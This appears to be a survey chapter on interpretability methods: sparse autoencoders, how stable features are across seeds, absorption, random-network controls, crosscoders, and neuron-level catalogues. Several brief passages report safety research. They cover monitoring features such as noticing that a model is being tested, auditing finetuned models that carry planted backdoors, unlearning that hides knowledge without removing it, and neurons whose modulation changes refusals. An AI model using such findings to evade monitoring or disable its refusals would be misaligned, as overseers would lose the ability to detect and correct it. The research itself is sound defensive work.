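Developers have to plan a network's regions before they train it, but researchers can apply a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to any finished model whose activations they can record. The SAE is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite those activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers treat each entry as a feature of the model. A dictionary of thousands of labelled features looks a lot like a cell atlas, and many researchers have hoped it could serve the same purpose.

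### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the model and record the activation vector *x* for each token at one place, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The *encoder* turns this vector into a *code*, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc*x* + *b*enc)

Most of these numbers are zero. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction by its number in the code and adds up the results:

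*x̂* = *W*dec*f* + *b*dec

The columns of *W*dec are the directions, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts both matrices and both lists of constants to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes the numbers in the code towards zero, and λ sets its strength. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the code smaller and the directions longer.

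The dictionary usually has far more features than the activation vector has coordinates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. Each SAE used only about 35 to 44 features per token on average. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an SAE could recover the overlapping features because few of them are present at once.

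As a small example, suppose the activation vector is *x* = (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features whose meanings we already know.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Constant | Sum | Code | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1, −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Square | −2, 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Blue square | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | (0.6, 0.8) |

With decoder constants of zero, the reconstruction is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. If λ is 0.4, the penalty is 1.92 and the total loss is 1.96. Reconstructing the vector perfectly as 3 × blue + 4 × square would raise the penalty to 2.8. A code of exactly 5 for "blue square" would also reconstruct it perfectly, but the total loss would be slightly higher, at 2.00, which is why this kind of SAE tends to make its codes a little too small.

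A common alternative, the TopK SAE, has no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero.

### Labels and catalogues

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number but no name. To label a feature, researchers collect passages that activate it and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They then check the description. In *detection* scoring, a language model receives the description and a mixture of passages, and must pick out the ones that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it receives passages with some tokens marked, and must judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

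The best-known public catalogue of features is the website Neuronpedia. Each feature's page shows passages with the activating tokens highlighted, along with the output tokens that the feature makes most and least likely. According to its blog, *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia open-sourced its software and four terabytes of data in March 2025. The site has since added other parts of models, including more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models in June 2026.

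A feature in such a catalogue has an exact address. Feature 6510 in one of Google DeepMind's public SAEs for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B responds to tokens that start with S. Anyone can download the SAE, find the feature and ablate it by subtracting its contribution from the activations. The address, like a unit's number in a published checkpoint, identifies the same feature for everyone who uses the same files.

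### How a dictionary resembles an atlas

| | Cell atlas | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | RNA counts for each cell | Activations for each token |
| Method | Clustering | Sparse sums of learned directions |
| Resolution | Threshold for splitting clusters | Number of features and how many can be active |
| Names | Region, marker genes and messenger | Description by a language model |
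| Access for experiments | Viruses and mouse lines | Ablating a feature or adding its direction |

Both methods can start without labels, and both give experimenters specific targets to study. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use features in safety work. They find transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which features are active, such as ones for distress or for noticing that the model is being tested. They can then monitor other transcripts for the same features.

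A cell atlas assigns each cell to one cluster, whereas an SAE breaks an activation vector into dozens of features. An SAE is therefore mathematically closer to the matrix factorization that Dylan Kotliar and colleagues used to describe a cell as a sum of gene programs.

More importantly, a cell exists before anyone classifies it, while a feature is a product of the method. If two atlases disagree about a neuron in the hypothalamus, researchers can go back and examine its shape or connections. They can also go back to an activation vector that two SAEs decompose differently, but it is only a list of numbers, with no visible division into features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this the problem of carving a network "at its joints".

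A small change of method can produce quite different features. Anthropic trained one SAE on the activations for each token, as is usual, and another on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation. In one test conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active features in the per-token SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Both may describe the model correctly, but researchers who report active features have to say which SAE produced them.

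### Different seeds, different features

If features belong to the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Features, like hidden units, have an arbitrary order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them one to one by solving a linear assignment problem, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

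Paulo and Belrose found that separately trained SAEs shared only 30% of their features when each had about 131,000 features and was trained on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. When they trained nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One in the first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label got a detection score of 0.87. The second SAE had nothing like it, and the algorithm paired it with a feature for short groups of letters inside longer words.

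The share of features that reappear in another run depends a lot on the SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and estimated each feature's chance of reappearing. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared three seeds at several sparsity levels. Both teams counted a feature as reappearing if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in the other SAE.

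| Study | Model | Features in the SAE | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Shared between two seeds | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Shared between two seeds | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | In at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, 64 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | In both other runs | 64% |
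| Lim and colleagues, 256 active | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | In both other runs | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries get larger and rises with longer training. Even after 10 billion tokens, though, about 8% of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting reappeared in almost no other run. In all three studies the SAEs saw the same text in the same order, so SAEs from two laboratories that chose their own training data would probably agree less.

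Researchers disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. In the first two studies, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the reverse on Pythia-160M. Their score, the average cosine between paired features, reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs. This average includes rarely active features, and their ReLU SAE had many of them, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

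In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a ReLU SAE had a higher share of stable features than a TopK SAE of similar sparsity (81% versus 52%), but it explained less of the variance in the activations (83% versus 89%).

### Which features come back

Features that are active more often recur more reliably. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine between paired features rose from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common. Recurring features also seem to affect the model's predictions more. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable features because those are active less often. Labels for unstable features were also more superficial, with 39% mentioning a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

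This makes the low shares less worrying for someone who wants landmarks, because the features most worth finding are the ones most likely to be there. But a rare feature can also be important. A model may seldom have reason to deceive anyone, yet a safety researcher would want to find the feature for deception in every SAE.

Researchers can even guess which features will recur across seeds after training a single SAE. Lim and colleagues found that the best single predictor is crowding, measured by how similar a feature's direction is to those of its ten nearest neighbours. More crowded features are more likely to recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding identifies the stable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Combining six such measures raises this to 87%. The researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable, reasoning that every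 seed would have to find an isolated direction but could divide up a crowded region in many ways.

A feature with many close neighbours could pass the test by being matched to the wrong one. To rule this out, Lim and colleagues compared when the matched features were active. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best matches had almost none. This is good evidence that the matches are real, because the team had matched the features by direction alone.

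Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, applies a harder test by checking whether matched features do the same thing. Li ablated a feature in a vision model, separately ablated its partner from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. None passed when the partner came from an SAE with random directions, or when Li shuffled the partners.

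Li also gives a formula for how much the two features' contributions differ at the layer where they act, relative to the size of the first:

1 + *r*² − 2*rc*ρ

Here *c* is the cosine between the directions, ρ measures how well the features' codes agree across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li predicted that a pair would pass if the formula gave a value of at most 0.25. On the first set of test images, these predictions were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

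By this formula, the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. If two features are active on exactly the same tokens (ρ = 1) and their directions have a cosine of 0.7, the result is 0.51 even with the most favourable ratio, *r* = 0.7. That is twice the limit, and the cosine would have to be at least 0.87 to meet it. Counting every pair above 0.7 as the same feature therefore probably overstates how many features an experimenter could swap between SAEs, although Li tested only vision models.

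### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary with more features makes finer distinctions. Leask and colleagues cite an example from earlier work at Anthropic, in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It resembles dividing a subclass of cells into clusters, and it does little harm as long as the resulting features remain easy to recognise.

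*Absorption* causes more trouble. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that feature 6510, which represents tokens that start with S, does not activate on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S in the model's activations. A feature for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of that direction.

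Ablation confirmed that this second feature had replaced the first in representing "starts with S". On the token "short", ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other feature did. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had little effect.

The sparsity penalty favors absorption whenever one property implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with a strength of 1. Two separate features reconstruct the vector with codes that add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a code of √2, or about 1.41. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

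Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who ablates "starts with S" to see what depends on spelling will miss "short" and probably other words, because the feature's label doesn't list its exceptions. A Pvalb stain also misses some cells, but a full RNA profile still identifies them. A feature's exceptions, however, depend on what else is in the dictionary.

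### Are there canonical units?

Leask and colleagues asked whether some size of dictionary gives *canonical* units, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller features). To test completeness, they added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information missing from the smaller SAE, while one that made it worse duplicated information already there.

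Of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 features. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The larger SAE also reconstructed activations better, especially on text where features like this were active. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some features as well as blurring distinctions.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of the original 49,152. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given these decompositions, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, although the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the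 variance in the directions.

The blue square example shows why this happens. Activating one combined feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty than activating two separate ones, so an SAE with spare capacity will learn combinations. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every object, but a larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and activate only one per object. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right, and advise researchers to try several and choose the one that suits the task.

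Cell atlases also depend on a choice of resolution, so that alone is no reason to reject dictionaries. But findings are harder to translate between SAEs of different sizes than between levels of a cell atlas. Every cluster of cells belongs to a known subclass, whereas a feature from a large SAE may combine several features from a small one.

### SAEs on random networks

Good labels are weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports on SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Labels for the random models' features often scored about as well on average as labels for the trained models' features, especially at the larger sizes. Reconstruction measures were often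 similar too. Label scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network can produce features that are easy to label because text itself has structure. The word "car" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random weights turn it into a similar pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn a feature for "car" from an untrained network.

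Heap and colleagues note that SAEs may still capture much more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average label scores don't show it. Another measure did show a difference. In trained models, the features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract things, while in random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

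Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomized parts of the SAE. They fixed the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at their random starting values, or let the decoder's directions move only a little, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. When the researchers used features to edit what the model knew, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

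The same team made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four kinds of SAE they tested accounted for about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, almost all common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when its dictionary is mostly wrong.

Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds is a better control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights and found that the share of stable features fell sharply, even though many still had convincing labels. Li's ablation test also rejected every pair that involved an SAE with random directions. Whether a feature recurs across seeds and has the same effect each time is much more relevant to its use as a landmark than whether it has a plausible name.

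### Making dictionaries more consistent

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency for every SAE and choose their settings to improve it. If the same features recurred across SAEs, researchers would need to label each one only once. The paper also cites a theorem that gives some reason for optimism. Suppose every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* features, and no two such sums give the same vector. With enough varied data, any two dictionaries that fit perfectly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features.

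Real SAEs don't fit perfectly, and nobody knows how many features a language model has. In Song and colleagues' simulations, the quality of the match depended on how the number of true features compared with the dictionary's size. With 80 true features and a dictionary of 160, the SAE's features matched the true ones closely, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs matched each other less well, at 0.77. The dictionary had spare entries, so each run could learn any of several good candidates for the same true feature. With 800 true features and a dictionary of 80, the figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. A language model is probably closer to the second case.

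Other methods combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This is probably the most practical fix so far, since it needed only a modest number of runs. But the further training made some of the chosen features less like those in other runs, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction. The pooled dictionary also still covers only one layer of one model.

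### Structure larger than a single feature

Unstable features may be different ways of dividing the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with artificial activations made from 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost perfectly. A typical feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided in many equally good ways.

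The unstable features of GPT-2 behaved similarly. Individually they rarely recurred, but the directions that best summarised them in one SAE also summarised them well in another. However, by the researchers' measure, the region they share takes up about 60% of the dimensions of the residual stream, compared with about 80% for the stable features, so knowing that a feature lies there only slightly narrows down what it might be.

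Groups of related features might make better landmarks. In 2024, Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues reported that features that are often active on the same text tend to have similar directions. For example, features for mathematics and computer code form a "lobe", which they compared to the functional lobes seen in brain scans. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that often fewer than half of an SAE's features persist across seeds, but that broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

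If they are, a researcher could look for the mathematics lobe in any SAE for a model, even if the features inside it varied. This would give her something like a brain region. She would still need to show that the lobe reflects the model's own organisation and not just the words that texts about mathematics share.

### One dictionary for several models

Even a perfectly consistent SAE describes only one model. A *crosscoder*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, learns a single code for several layers or several models. To compare two models, researchers give both the same text. The crosscoder combines their activations into one code and reconstructs each model's activations from it, using a separate set of directions for each. If only one model uses a feature, the feature's direction in the other model should shrink towards zero.

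*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a related method to vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model, and every decoder reconstructs its own model's activations from that code. A given feature, such as feature 500, therefore has to represent roughly the same thing in every model. *SPARC* (2025) argues that a feature can still be active in one model and inactive in another on the same input. Its method forces exactly the same features to be active in all the models, and also works between images and text.

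In a shared dictionary, a feature has the same index across models, which is not true of hidden units or ordinary SAE features. But *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that shared-dictionary methods align concepts only by index. Each model still has its own version of the concept and needs its own encoder and decoder.

The training loss also rewards the correspondence, so a shared feature number is weaker evidence of a match than a shared marker gene. Li's test would provide more independent evidence by ablating the feature in each model and checking whether both get worse at the same things. Researchers would also have to repeat the joint training from another seed, since a shared dictionary could be as sensitive to its starting weights as an ordinary one.

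## Using a model's own neurons as named parts

The features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) change noticeably from one training run to the next. A model's hidden neurons need no extra training and, like cells, exist before anyone catalogues them. But most researchers had given up on cataloguing neurons because so many looked polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. In 2026 several groups argued that neurons are good enough to use as catalogue entries, at least in current language models.

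### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured *m*, the model's score for the correct verb form ("have") minus its score for the wrong one ("has"). To test a circuit, they held everything outside it at its average activation and calculated

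faithfulness = (*m* for the circuit alone − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* for the whole model − *m* with everything ablated)

If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the fully ablated model scores 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which should bring the same ratio close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

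About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, and circuits of SAE features did no better at that size. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the MLP block's outputs instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. Those output coordinates have no activation function, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better estimate of each neuron's importance, multiplying the change in its activation by the neuron's effect on *m* in a copy of the model that treats the nonlinear steps as linear.

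The team then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced the answer to 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Researchers at Anthropic had found the same categories in a different model, using a learned dictionary. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer, except for the "states" group. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model output the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing just neuron 8079 in layer 23 made the model output the state instead of its capital.

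The match between the two models is suggestive, but the team already knew the six categories when it chose the 23 neurons by hand. The full set of 257 is also too large for a person to understand easily. Arora and colleagues want better ways to group neurons, and the communities that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama are one candidate.

### Neurons with one main job

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, written at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim. It estimates that roughly 90% of *neuron poles* in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The gated neurons of current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and the two may have different effects.

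Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says that the figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. An automatic tool also attributed several unrelated jobs to it. The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. Counting weaker activations or drawing narrower categories will change the figures.

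Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so one can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to the neurons.

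Cammarata also helped write *Zoom In*, and now thinks that its best-known evidence for tangled networks, most famously a unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, was misread. Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle in InceptionV1 mostly to a design that overloaded the later layers and to weak tools that made those layers look more tangled. *Zoom In* also described a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car in superposition for later units to recover. According to Cammarata, no later unit reads that combination, and nobody has published a second circuit like it.

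Retraining a network gives better evidence about why its neurons are hard to interpret than rereading old examples does. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data. In the new network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. So a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original layer was hard to interpret.

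Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and in the larger ones this neuron was replaced by several for specific kinds. If the networks used superposition, we would expect the small ones to combine unrelated things in one neuron.

Neurons in language models can also acquire new meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern *recursive generalization*. A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic, but someone with the earlier checkpoints could see how its meanings are connected.

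Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the hidden neurons, because the stream has a much greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, dictionaries may still be useful for the stream even if researchers can read the neurons directly.

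### Predicting when a neuron fires

A catalogue entry should let researchers predict what a neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.

They first measured how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would lower the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 6%. A description of a neuron therefore mostly has to cover its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

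Tigges and colleagues next grouped each neuron's strong activations into *modes*, according to which earlier neurons caused the activation and which later neurons used it. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but found that even these usually had only a few modes.

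Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model guessed the neuron's activation token by token. For strong activations, replacing the real values with these guesses avoided 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be avoided.
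- **Writing new text.** A model wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of the three. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would score well. A test that required telling Colorado from Utah would be harder. The simulation result is more convincing because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token and on whether the differences affect the model.

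A catalogue of readable neurons could still leave out important ones. DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that the readable ones were no more important than the unreadable ones. Tigges and colleagues found that the model depends most on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This only partly addresses the problem, because it compares strong activations with weak ones rather than readable neurons with unreadable ones.

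### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's effect on the model can be simpler than the list of things that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons write to the residual stream. To read a neuron's output weights, *w*, they used the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers had introduced earlier in the year. It averages, over many prompts and positions, how a small change to the stream at layer ℓ affects the stream at the last layer:

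*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*last / ∂*h*ℓ

Multiplying *w* by *J*ℓ and then by the matrix that turns the stream into predictions gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the neuron makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description, which is based on when it activates, doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, although its output has a single function.

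Part of the disagreement over polysemanticity is therefore about whether to describe a neuron by its inputs or its outputs. Lange and colleagues ran into the same problem when they got different groups by clustering units by inputs and by outputs. "Adds John" is a good description for someone who wants to change the model's answers, but it would mislead someone who wanted to use the neuron to detect discussions of the Gospels.

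Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

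Anthropic reports that some positions contribute very noisy values to the J-lens average, and has developed a version that mostly discards them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the lens reads single tokens, although many concepts take several, and that its readings are most informative in the middle layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, those layers ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

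### Catalogues of every neuron

Several atlases now list a model's neurons by layer and number. In 2024, the research group Transluce published descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron, and Transluce kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to interpret their circuits. Goodfire released an atlas alongside the work of Tigges and colleagues.

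The *Neuron Persona Library* catalogues the 442,368 hidden neurons of Qwen3-8B by their effect on the model's answer to "Who are you?" Each neuron was pushed up and then down, and the question was asked each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model answered that it was someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 in layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus.

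These entries are much weaker landmarks than they look. The makers started with a push 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. A neuron may have no such effect at its normal strength or on another prompt. Claude Haiku wrote the labels, and no human has checked them. The replies are fairly repeatable, though. The makers retested 580 clear personas in three ways, and 536 reappeared.

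More careful selection can make neurons useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions, their J-lens readings and the passages that activate them most. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

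### More neurons per token in larger models

The figure of 7.8% from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), which a group called inneratom-ai posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of models without experts, the share fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed for each token went up:

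| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This doesn't contradict the 200-neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, which explain only the choice between two forms of a verb. Preserving the model's whole prediction is much harder. But the rise matters for Cammarata's account of growth. If larger models only replaced a general car neuron with several specific ones, representing a given car should take about as many neurons as before. Larger models probably also do more computation for each token, so a complete explanation gets longer even if every neuron in it is readable.

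inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure is less extreme than it appears. Tigges and colleagues left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting its neurons, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would have allowed them to keep 12% for the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. They looked almost as selective when the group sorted the tokens with k-means instead, which means that sorting the tokens produced much of the apparent selectivity. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model or tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

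Another objection is that readable parts don't yet explain complex behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by testingthewaters, argues that a good explanation should predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen, and should at least be more informative than reading the prompt. Testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used and proposes harder ones, including patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Predicting when one neuron fires is much easier than predicting what thousands of neurons will do together on such texts.

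Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The company's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing models into components, but now puts more effort into immediate safety work and into describing model cognition at other levels. Lindsey's main reason is that safety work needs interpretability now, so the change is not evidence that neurons are unreadable. But it suggests that a complete catalogue of components is no longer the team's most urgent goal.

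### Taking a description to another model

A well-described neuron is a good landmark within its checkpoint, but its description would be much more useful if it also held for other models.

Each neuron keeps its number when a model is finetuned, and it often seems to keep its function too. Shone and Dunlap compared every neuron in finetuned models with the same neuron in the base version. Other researchers had deliberately given these models problems to study, such as a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Shone and Dunlap concluded that finetuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, and that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also studied finetuning methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, most of which appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

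*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) similarly finds only small changes in which neurons are active when it compares Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models before and after finetuning for particular subjects. In Llama, however, the changes rose sharply in the last layers, so descriptions of neurons in those layers may need more checking.

Turning a base model into a chat assistant may change what some of its neurons do. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) looked for the neurons that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in base and chat versions of Llama and Qwen models. In both versions, these neurons were concentrated in the last layers. Changing their activations affected whether the chat versions refused a request, but in the base versions it mainly changed the content of the text. Because the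 team selected the neurons separately for each version, the results don't show that any single neuron changed its function, but they do suggest that researchers should recheck what a neuron does before applying its description from a base model to the chat version.

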